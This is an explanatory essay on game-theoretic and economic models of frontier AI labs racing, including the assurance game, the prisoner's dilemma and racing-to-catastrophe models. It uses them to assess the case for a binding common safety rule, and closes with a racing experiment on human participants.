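# Common knowledge and mutual binding as a reason to regulate competing AI developers

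## The argument for a shared rule and the two games behind it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies, known in the field as frontier developers or labs, compete for customers, researchers and computing power. Safety work takes time and money, so each lab has to decide how much of it to do while its rivals keep developing their models. The argument examined here holds that labs that all want to be careful may still end up careless, because each has to guess what the others will do, and that a rule binding on all of them could get them out of this position. Unlike most of the usual reasons for regulating a company, this argument doesn't assume that the company is at fault, whether by doing careless work, hiding defects or leaving other people to pay for the damage.

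Racing, in what follows, means advancing AI capabilities as fast as possible at the expense of safety work or caution. Pacing means holding the advance back so that safety work can keep up, and a careful lab is one that paces. The argument then runs like this:

1. Competition rewards speed over safety.
2. Developers would still prefer that all of them be careful than that all of them race.
3. A developer that is willing to be careful will race if it doubts that its rivals will hold back.
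4. A rule that is public, verified and enforced on every developer removes the doubt, and with it the reward for breaking ranks.
5. So even a trustworthy developer has reason to want the rule.

The fifth premise is really a conclusion from the other four. It makes the argument unusual because it means a company can ask for regulation without admitting wrongdoing. People inside the labs recognise the predicament. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

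Whether the five premises are consistent with one another depends on exactly what each lab stands to gain and lose. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, is the natural tool for checking this.

### Two labs, two tables

In the game, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race. For every combination of choices, each lab has a payoff, a number for how much it values that outcome, counting everything from profit and reputation to how its leaders feel about causing a disaster. The numbers below are illustrations. Their order determines how the game comes out, and the size of the gaps between them determines how much trust the labs need.

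In both tables, two careful labs get 10 each. Two racing labs get 4 each, because neither has gained on the other and both now have more dangerous systems. A careful lab facing a racer gets 0, because it loses the market and the racer still releases its hasty system. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that a real lab pausing by itself would accomplish little, and Anthropic concedes that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

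The tables differ only in what a lab gets by racing while its rival is careful. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, the lone racer gets 8.

| Assurance game | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 8 |
| **Lab A races** | A 8, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the lone racer gets 12.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
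|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| **Lab A races** | A 12, B 0 | A 4, B 4 |

Comparing the rows within each column shows which choice is better for A. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B is careful, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by being careful. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, an option that is best for a player whatever the others do. B's position mirrors A's, so both labs race and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by being careful.

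The assurance game has no dominant strategy. If B is careful, A does better to be careful too (10 against 8), and if B races, A does better to race (4 against 0). Each player's best choice therefore depends on what the other will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both labs race. The assurance game has two in which each lab makes a definite choice, one where both are careful and one where both race. (In a third, each lab picks at random and is careful two times in three, but this equilibrium is unstable and matters mainly because the same two-thirds appears below.) Two labs can therefore stay in the racing equilibrium indefinitely, even though both would prefer the careful one and neither is making a mistake.

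In the assurance game, a lab does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Suppose lab A thinks lab B will be careful with probability p. If A is careful, it gets 10 if B is also careful and 0 if B races, so its expected payoff is 10p. If A races, it gets 8 if B is careful and 4 if B races, so its expected payoff is 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. Being careful is better when 10p is greater than 4 + 4p, which means p is above two-thirds. A lab that is only 60 percent sure of its rival will therefore race, even though it would most prefer that both labs be careful.

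The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives racing a value of 4 + 8p, which exceeds the 10p from being careful at every probability. Being certain that the rival will be careful does not help. If anything, it makes matters worse, because the lab then knows that racing would earn it 12 points.

### Assurance or incentives

The two games therefore call for different remedies. In the assurance game, each lab needs good enough reason to believe that the other will hold back and that the other believes the same of it. Neither needs a reward or a penalty, so inspections or open records might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only remedy is to change the payoffs, because no amount of information changes the result.

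A fine on racing shows how. Take 3 points from any lab that races in the prisoner's dilemma. The lone racer's 12 becomes 9, below the 10 from mutual care, and mutual racing falls from 4 to 1. But a lab that expects its rival to race will still race, fine and all, because 1 is better than 0. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each lab now has to be more than half sure of the other. Only a fine above 4 makes care the dominant strategy. (All this assumes that racers always get caught. If they get caught half the time, the fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect on a lab that weighs the odds.)

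So under moderate enforcement, doubt becomes the problem for the labs. This is a good reason for the fourth premise to require a rule that is public and verified as well as enforced.

The two tables also weaken the third premise somewhat, because doubt about rivals drives the racing only in the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so the labs would go on racing even if every doubt vanished. Someone who believes the labs are in an assurance game can fairly ask whether they need a law at all, since transparency and some outside checking might be enough. Someone who believes they are in a prisoner's dilemma will think transparency is useless without penalties. Both can accept that a shared rule would help, but they will disagree about which part of the rule makes it effective.

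The fifth premise holds in both games, for slightly different reasons. In the assurance game, an effective rule takes away nothing the lab wanted, since racing alone was never its best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule takes away the chance of 12, but the lab had little prospect of getting that because its rival would race too. The rule raises the lab's payoff from 4 to 10.

### The collective action analysis of 2019

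Much of this reasoning was already in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI. They worried about a race to the bottom, in which competitors lower safety in response to one another until all are less safe than each would like. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs too. In the extreme case, they suggest, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile.

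An obvious objection is that drug companies also profit from reaching the market early but do not behave this way. Askell and colleagues replied that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive in older industries, which has raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't judge the safety of a complex model, much of the harm would fall on third parties, and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's ability to pay. They acknowledged that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. Latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, and where that is true the first premise is much weaker.

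They class the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, and their definition deserves some attention. The philosopher Jon Elster, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, had required two things of such a problem: everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do, and yet each does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". The second condition describes the prisoner's dilemma and excludes the assurance game. Askell and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, that each does better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do. Two labs in an assurance game who distrust each other now qualify. The change is small and it matters a good deal, because it lets a single analysis cover labs that are tempted and labs that are merely afraid. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the race to the bottom as having a single equilibrium, which fits only the prisoner's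 dilemma.)

They then write out a two-player table with letters in place of numbers. Let a be the payoff from mutual care, b the payoff to a careful lab facing a racer, c the payoff to a lone racer and d the payoff from mutual racing. A lab that puts probability p on its rival being careful should be careful itself when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

This is the general form of the calculation above. Each of its five quantities corresponds to one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation. The last column below applies each factor to the prisoner's dilemma while holding the other numbers fixed.

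| Factor | Place in the tables | Can it alone make mutual care an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability p | No |
| Shared upside | Mutual care: 10 | Yes, if it rises above 12 |
| Low exposure | Careful lab facing a racer: 0 | No |
| Low advantage | Lone racer: 8 or 12 | Yes, if it falls below 10 |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing: 4 | No |

In the assurance game, all five help. With the numbers used here, shifting any one of the four payoffs by 2 points in the right direction lowers the trust a lab needs from two-thirds to one-half. The effect is the same whether the 2 points raise the payoff for a careful lab that gets left behind or lower the payoff for the lab that leaves it behind.

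In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual care can be an equilibrium only if its payoff of 10 exceeds what a lone racer gets, so one of those two payoffs has to change. Suppose a government tries to reduce exposure instead, with compensation that raises the payoff of careful labs that lose out from 0 to 5. A lab facing a racer will now stay careful, but a lab facing a careful rival will still race to get 12, so the likely result is one racer and one subsidised careful lab. Askell and colleagues classify such cases separately as anti-coordination games, in which more trust in the other player makes a player less willing to cooperate. They also note that the stag hunt is easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

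The 2019 paper considers two forms of regulation. A government can remove the option of underinvesting in safety, which in the tables means deleting the racing row and column and leaving only the cell worth 10 to each developer. Or it can penalise underinvestment through fines and sanctions, which lowers the payoffs for racing alone and for racing together. The paper's recommendations, however, lean towards steps that companies could mostly take themselves: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests, joint research, openness to oversight, and added incentives for high standards. A reader could conclude that industry might solve much of the problem without legislation. The paper also recognises that not every collective action problem needs solving. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it benefits their customers. The paper's aim is for labs to stop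 competing by underinvesting in safety while continuing to compete on everything else.

Askell and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about tables like these. The first is that real labs interact repeatedly. A lab that races today may find its rival racing tomorrow, and that threat, together with the promise of continued restraint, can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma look more like a stag hunt. They therefore think one-shot tables tend to be too pessimistic, although very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round by leaving little time to punish anyone. The second is that the tables treat care as a yes-or-no choice that everyone can see. In practice, safety work comes in degrees, and a rival may be unable to tell whether a lab has kept its word.

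### Which game the labs are in

Later writers disagree about which table fits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for international regulation, calls the situation of companies and countries a prisoner's dilemma, stresses the lack of third-party enforcement, and proposes shared legal rules as the way out. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that AI development meets conditions under which acceleration by everyone is the only equilibrium, although all would be better off with coordinated restraint. The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns nations racing towards artificial general intelligence, instead form an assurance game: 5 to each side for mutual restraint, 3 to a side that races alone, 0 to the side left behind, and somewhere between 3 and 0 for mutual racing.

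The disagreement turns largely on how dangerous racing is for the racer. Take a lab that expects 12 from racing alone, and suppose it comes to believe there is one chance in three that the system it rushes out causes a disaster which leaves it with nothing. Its expected payoff drops to 8. Without any change in the market or the law, the lab has moved from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game. (The same risk would also lower the 4 from mutual racing, which only reduces the trust it needs.)

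Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this formally in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They count the 2019 paper among analyses of AI competition that lack a formal model, which seems fair, since a table of letters doesn't explain where the payoffs come from. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed, while safety advances at its own fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing, only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, both can be equilibria, as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing can be, and self-interested firms hold back even without a rule.

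The low-risk region matches the prisoner's dilemma only in part. Let g be the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of top development speed, let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and let β be the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), two evenly matched firms earn more when both race than when both keep pace with safety. The expression is the extra profit growth they get from not waiting. Such firms prefer racing together, so they face no dilemma and the second premise is false of them. A rule might still be right because a disaster would hurt everyone else, but that would be the ordinary case for regulation, and no firm would have a selfish reason to ask for it.

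So the argument holds only if labs take the danger seriously, but not so seriously that each would slow down regardless of what the others did. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm that speeds up can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

By late 2026 the heads of leading labs were making the argument themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *AI leaders beg* as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed safety standards shared by all labs.

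## How competition pushes safety below what developers want

A lab that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers have built several mathematical models of how much competing labs would cut their precautions. In most of these models, the labs end up with less safety than they themselves want, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions.

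### Teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never finish their AIs.

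Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely, so µ measures how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds 1 point to a team's score. A reckless but mediocre team will usually lose if µ is 10, but it will beat any fully careful team if µ is 0.5.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

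Take three teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this fairly realistic, since a developer may know its resources without knowing how hard the problem is.) All three start at full safety, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning. One of them considers lowering its safety by 0.01:

1. Its score rises by 0.01, which raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or 0.005.
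2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at full safety. The gain is therefore 0.005.
3. If the team was going to win anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster. That costs 0.01 × 1/3, or about 0.0033.

The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety, and so do the others. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain, 0.005 × s, equals the loss, 0.0033, which happens at s = 2/3.

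All three teams have cut safety by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins, but it now causes a disaster one time in three. This lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.22.

This race is closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game, because each team wanted to cut safety even starting from a point where all of them were fully safe. So more trust between the teams would not have stopped them.

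### More rivals and more enmity

The same reasoning gives a general solution, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams lowers safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but a team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its missing precautions are less likely to matter. Enmity also lowers safety, by making a rival's victory worse.

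Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
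| 3 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Halving the enmity between three teams cuts the risk more than removing one of the teams does. More teams usually mean more danger, but if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. For example, with enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of skill, at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

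### Why information makes this race more dangerous

Risk rises from left to right in every row of the table. This is the model's best-known result, and it seems to count against the hope that openness will make a race safer.

When each team knows its own capability, weak teams take more risks, since they have little chance of winning otherwise. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them. With three teams and full enmity, this is c/3. The strongest possible team, with c = 2, therefore chooses 2/3, the same level every team chose when none knew its own capability. Every other team chooses less. The winner's capability averages 1.5, so its safety averages one-half.

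When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on Δ, its capability advantage over the second-placed team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the second team an expected payoff of at most s − Δ, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and it needs a lead of at least 1 to be completely safe.

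The difference in risk between private and public information grows as skill becomes more important. With three teams, full enmity and µ = 10, the risk is under 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 14 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With private information, a dangerous winner appears only if all three teams happen to be weak, whereas with public information it is enough for the top two to be close in capability.

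Public knowledge sometimes lowers the risk, though. With two teams and enmity and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private.

The assumption that the highest score always wins matters too. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models a race between two countries where luck also affects who wins. A parameter called decisiveness sets how strongly a lead improves the odds of winning. When capabilities are public, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close sharply cut their precautions. In the case they plot, which has high enmity, public knowledge makes the race safer than private knowledge does unless decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning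 and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War examples. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that the Soviet Union was more advanced than they had thought, and they gave new priority to their delayed satellite programme. Secrecy led the US Air Force to believe, wrongly, that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Examples picked to fit a model are weak evidence for it, but these make both effects plausible.

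The information result is a smaller problem for a shared rule on AI than it first appears, because it concerns what teams know about each other's capability, while the argument for a shared rule depends on labs knowing about each other's conduct. A regulator could in principle confirm that a lab had met a safety standard without revealing how advanced its newest model was. The result is a good reason to keep those two kinds of disclosure separate.

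### The prize and the shared danger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. The race became more dangerous because safety was now a public good, which each side could leave partly to the other. This version seems closer to the position of the frontier labs, since several companies run advanced systems at the same time.

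*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) centers on this shared danger. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

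Two forces make the labs hurry. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. The second is the hazard externality, the risk that a lab imposes on others. A lab that speeds up endangers all three companies but counts only the possible loss of its own future, so it ignores two-thirds of the damage it might do to the industry and all of the harm it might do to the public.

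Gan works out when a lab would accept one more month of delay. Suppose a month's delay by all three labs would lower the total hazard, a running sum of the monthly danger, by V percentage points. If one lab waits alone, the hazard falls by only V/3. The lab also loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money arrives a month later, and another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. It will therefore wait only if V/3 is at least 2.75, so V must be at least about 8.3. If a common rule delays all three labs, their odds of winning don't change and the hazard falls by the full V, so waiting is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25.

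Each extra month of delay removes less danger than the last, and the labs stop slowing down when V falls to the required level. The table gives the results, including two hypothetical cases in which Gan removes one force and keeps the other.

| | Lowest V that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
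| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting 3.1 percent into Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

The common rule in the last row gives the labs the highest combined payoff, so they would choose its 69 months if they could decide together. Gan's payoff formula implies that each lab would do more than three times as well under this rule as by racing, mainly because each would be far more likely to survive. This is a good numerical illustration of the argument's second premise.

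It is also extreme, because a research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and it is hard to imagine companies or governments keeping that up for nearly six years. If a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, it would set the share at 7.7 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

The contest's share of the danger depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the total reduction under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.

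The two orders give such different results because the forces multiply. The contest raises the loss from a month's delay from 0.25 to 2.75 percent, and the hazard externality then triples the V that a lab needs before it will accept that loss. Either force alone leads to very little racing, so it would be misleading to summarize the paper as finding that the contest causes 91 percent of the problem.

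### One careful lab against a rule for all

If one lab alone drops to the common-rule share of 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs did the same. With milder restraint, the fraction is only slightly larger. If one lab alone goes down to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

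Even the modest slowing by rivals is not guaranteed. Gan shows that, for small changes, rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The baseline numbers are exactly at the threshold between the two.

A promise by all three labs to keep to the common-rule share would not hold either. At that pace, a lab values a month's delay far less than a better chance at the prize, so each lab would gain by breaking the promise.

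Gan finds one arrangement that would slow the labs without any rule on speed. If every lab published all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each lab's research would move a single shared frontier. A lab would bring forward everyone's arrival and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so it would face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule.

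This is consistent with the finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are equally capable abandon all precautions, because the smallest cut in safety would put one of them ahead. Gan's labs share the findings themselves, not just their relative positions, so no lab can get ahead of the others.

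Real open-source releases fall far short of this ideal. They come late, leave out some of the labs' research, and are also available to foreign rivals. Catastrophe in Gan's model means losing control of AI, so the model does not count harm people could do deliberately with published methods.

Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. This result follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, so it is better read as a description of what the Accord leaves out than as a forecast.

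The Accord's audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety research. But when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 percent.

In that last result, the labs put 25 percent into safety and 75 percent into capability, which leaves nothing for customers. This works in Gan's model because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, but no real company could do it for long.

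### What Gan assumed and where the model breaks down

Most of the model's inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that offered them "for the sake of example". Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research. The top row of the table is therefore an input to the model, and the other rows follow from it.

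The results depend heavily on how much a head start is worth. If its value is halved, racing labs spend 8 percent on capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent. If its value is doubled, they spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent.

An even more basic assumption is that safety knowledge builds up over time, which is the only reason delay helps. Without it, going slowly would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. Gan set the rate of learning from another AI Futures Project guess, that a strict safety regime could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The project made that guess about a system of outside risk assessors, but Gan applied it to a 12-month pause.

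For some inputs the calibration fails altogether:

- If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50 percent an equilibrium. When its rivals choose 50 percent, a lab does better by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as fast as it can.
- If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the labs would spend more than 50 percent on capability research even with no prize to win. Impatience and the hazard externality would be enough.

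Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the risk, below the 12 percent limit. Those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But someone who takes the survey numbers at face value should not expect Gan's main results to apply.

Gan gives results for a probability of 25 percent, which a common rule reduces to about 4 percent. Removing the contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if it is done first, and 44 percent when averaged over both orders. At this lower level of danger, then, the hazard externality explains slightly more of the racing than the contest does.

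### Splitting the industry among more firms

More competitors also make matters worse in Gan's model. Two racing labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, with a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Three spend 50 percent, and four or more spend the maximum. These figures assume that an additional lab doesn't in itself increase the danger at a given pace. If it does, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

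Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms split the same pool, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

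They also find a critical number of firms above which the race is so dangerous that a firm can expect to lose rather than benefit from reaching AGI, yet the firms keep racing. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of its authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well keep racing and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and build it anyway. It also gives them an honest reason to ask for rules, as the fifth premise describes.

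Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also increases the risk if the number of firms is above the critical number, but reduces it if the number is below, because the firms then spend enough of the extra resources on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only a few competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about unilateral restraint. In their model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach leads its rivals to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, labs respond weakly or not at all to small acts of restraint, and when the prize is smaller, they respond by speeding up.

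Competition may also produce too much caution. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can cause a race to the bottom, which is more likely when the firms use similar technology. But firms may also wait for their rivals to run the risky experiments, so fewer enter the market than would be best for the industry.

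### From the models to real labs

The racing models all assume that moving faster leaves less room for safety, that being ahead is valuable, and that whoever causes a disaster suffers only part of the harm. Even developers that care only about their own interests can then end up with less safety than they want. If these assumptions hold, the models support the first two premises of the argument well.

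The third premise, that labs race because they doubt one another, has much less support. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, developers correctly anticipate how their rivals will behave and race anyway. Doubt matters more in the intermediate-risk case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where either racing or pacing can sustain itself. Anyone who believes that reassurance would be enough should therefore explain why the situation of real labs resembles that case.

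None of these papers measures what real labs do. Gan assumes a race and works backwards to estimate how much a month's head start is worth. The enmity and µ in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't be found in a company's accounts. The models also treat safety only as a disadvantage in the race, although a lab might win customers if its products fail less often, and they leave out the employees, investors and courts that might punish a careless company. Finding out whether labs cut their precautions when a rival speeds up requires evidence of how people and companies have behaved.

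## Evidence on how rivals respond to one another

Companies rarely let outsiders watch them decide how careful to be, so some researchers have studied people in artificial races instead. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran a company racing against one other. In every round the two chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development, and then saw each other's choice. The rules were:

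- A Safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice moved it 1.5.
- Two Safe choices paid 1 unit each that round and two Unsafe choices paid 2 each. If the choices differed, the Unsafe company got 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.
- The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Tied companies split the prize.
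- The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. (Tied companies ran the same risk, but losers did not.) The risk rose with the company's share of Unsafe choices, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

A winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time under the 60 percent cap therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table gives the expected payoffs for companies that make the same choice in every round, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

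| | 10 percent cap | 60 percent cap | 90 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe choices by participants | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

If these were the only two strategies, the 10 percent cap would create no dilemma, because two reckless companies do slightly better than two careful ones. The higher caps would create assurance games. Under the 60 percent cap, a company would need to be about 68 percent sure that its rival would play Safe throughout before doing so itself, compared with 3 percent under the 90 percent cap.

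But participants could mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a rival that always played Safe, a single Unsafe step in a nine-round race was enough to win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback even under the highest cap. Slight undercutting on safety also drives the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent caps, a comparison they had planned in advance. A participant's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. People took more risks under the 10 percent cap, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results, and it had a different mix of people, about 69 percent of them South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

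### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a participant would choose Unsafe. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. A participant who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one.

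Some of this may come from lasting differences between pairs. Another regression in the paper gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking. In it, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only 1.3 for a participant whose own last choice was Safe, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance. The roughly comparable figure without this adjustment is 1.9. The adjustment may remove too much, though. The software matched strangers at random, so a pair could easily have become risky because its members retaliated early on.

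The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both companies had played Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 34 percent higher for a participant one full step behind than for one who was level. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each participant's first choice. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to play it again. One reason may be that habitually choosing Unsafe puts a company in front.

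All these findings about rivals and position came from exploratory analysis, after the planned comparisons had found nothing. The response to a rival's last move is still fairly believable, because people in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also often copy their opponents. The effect of being behind needs a new experiment designed to test it.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves under the same rules.

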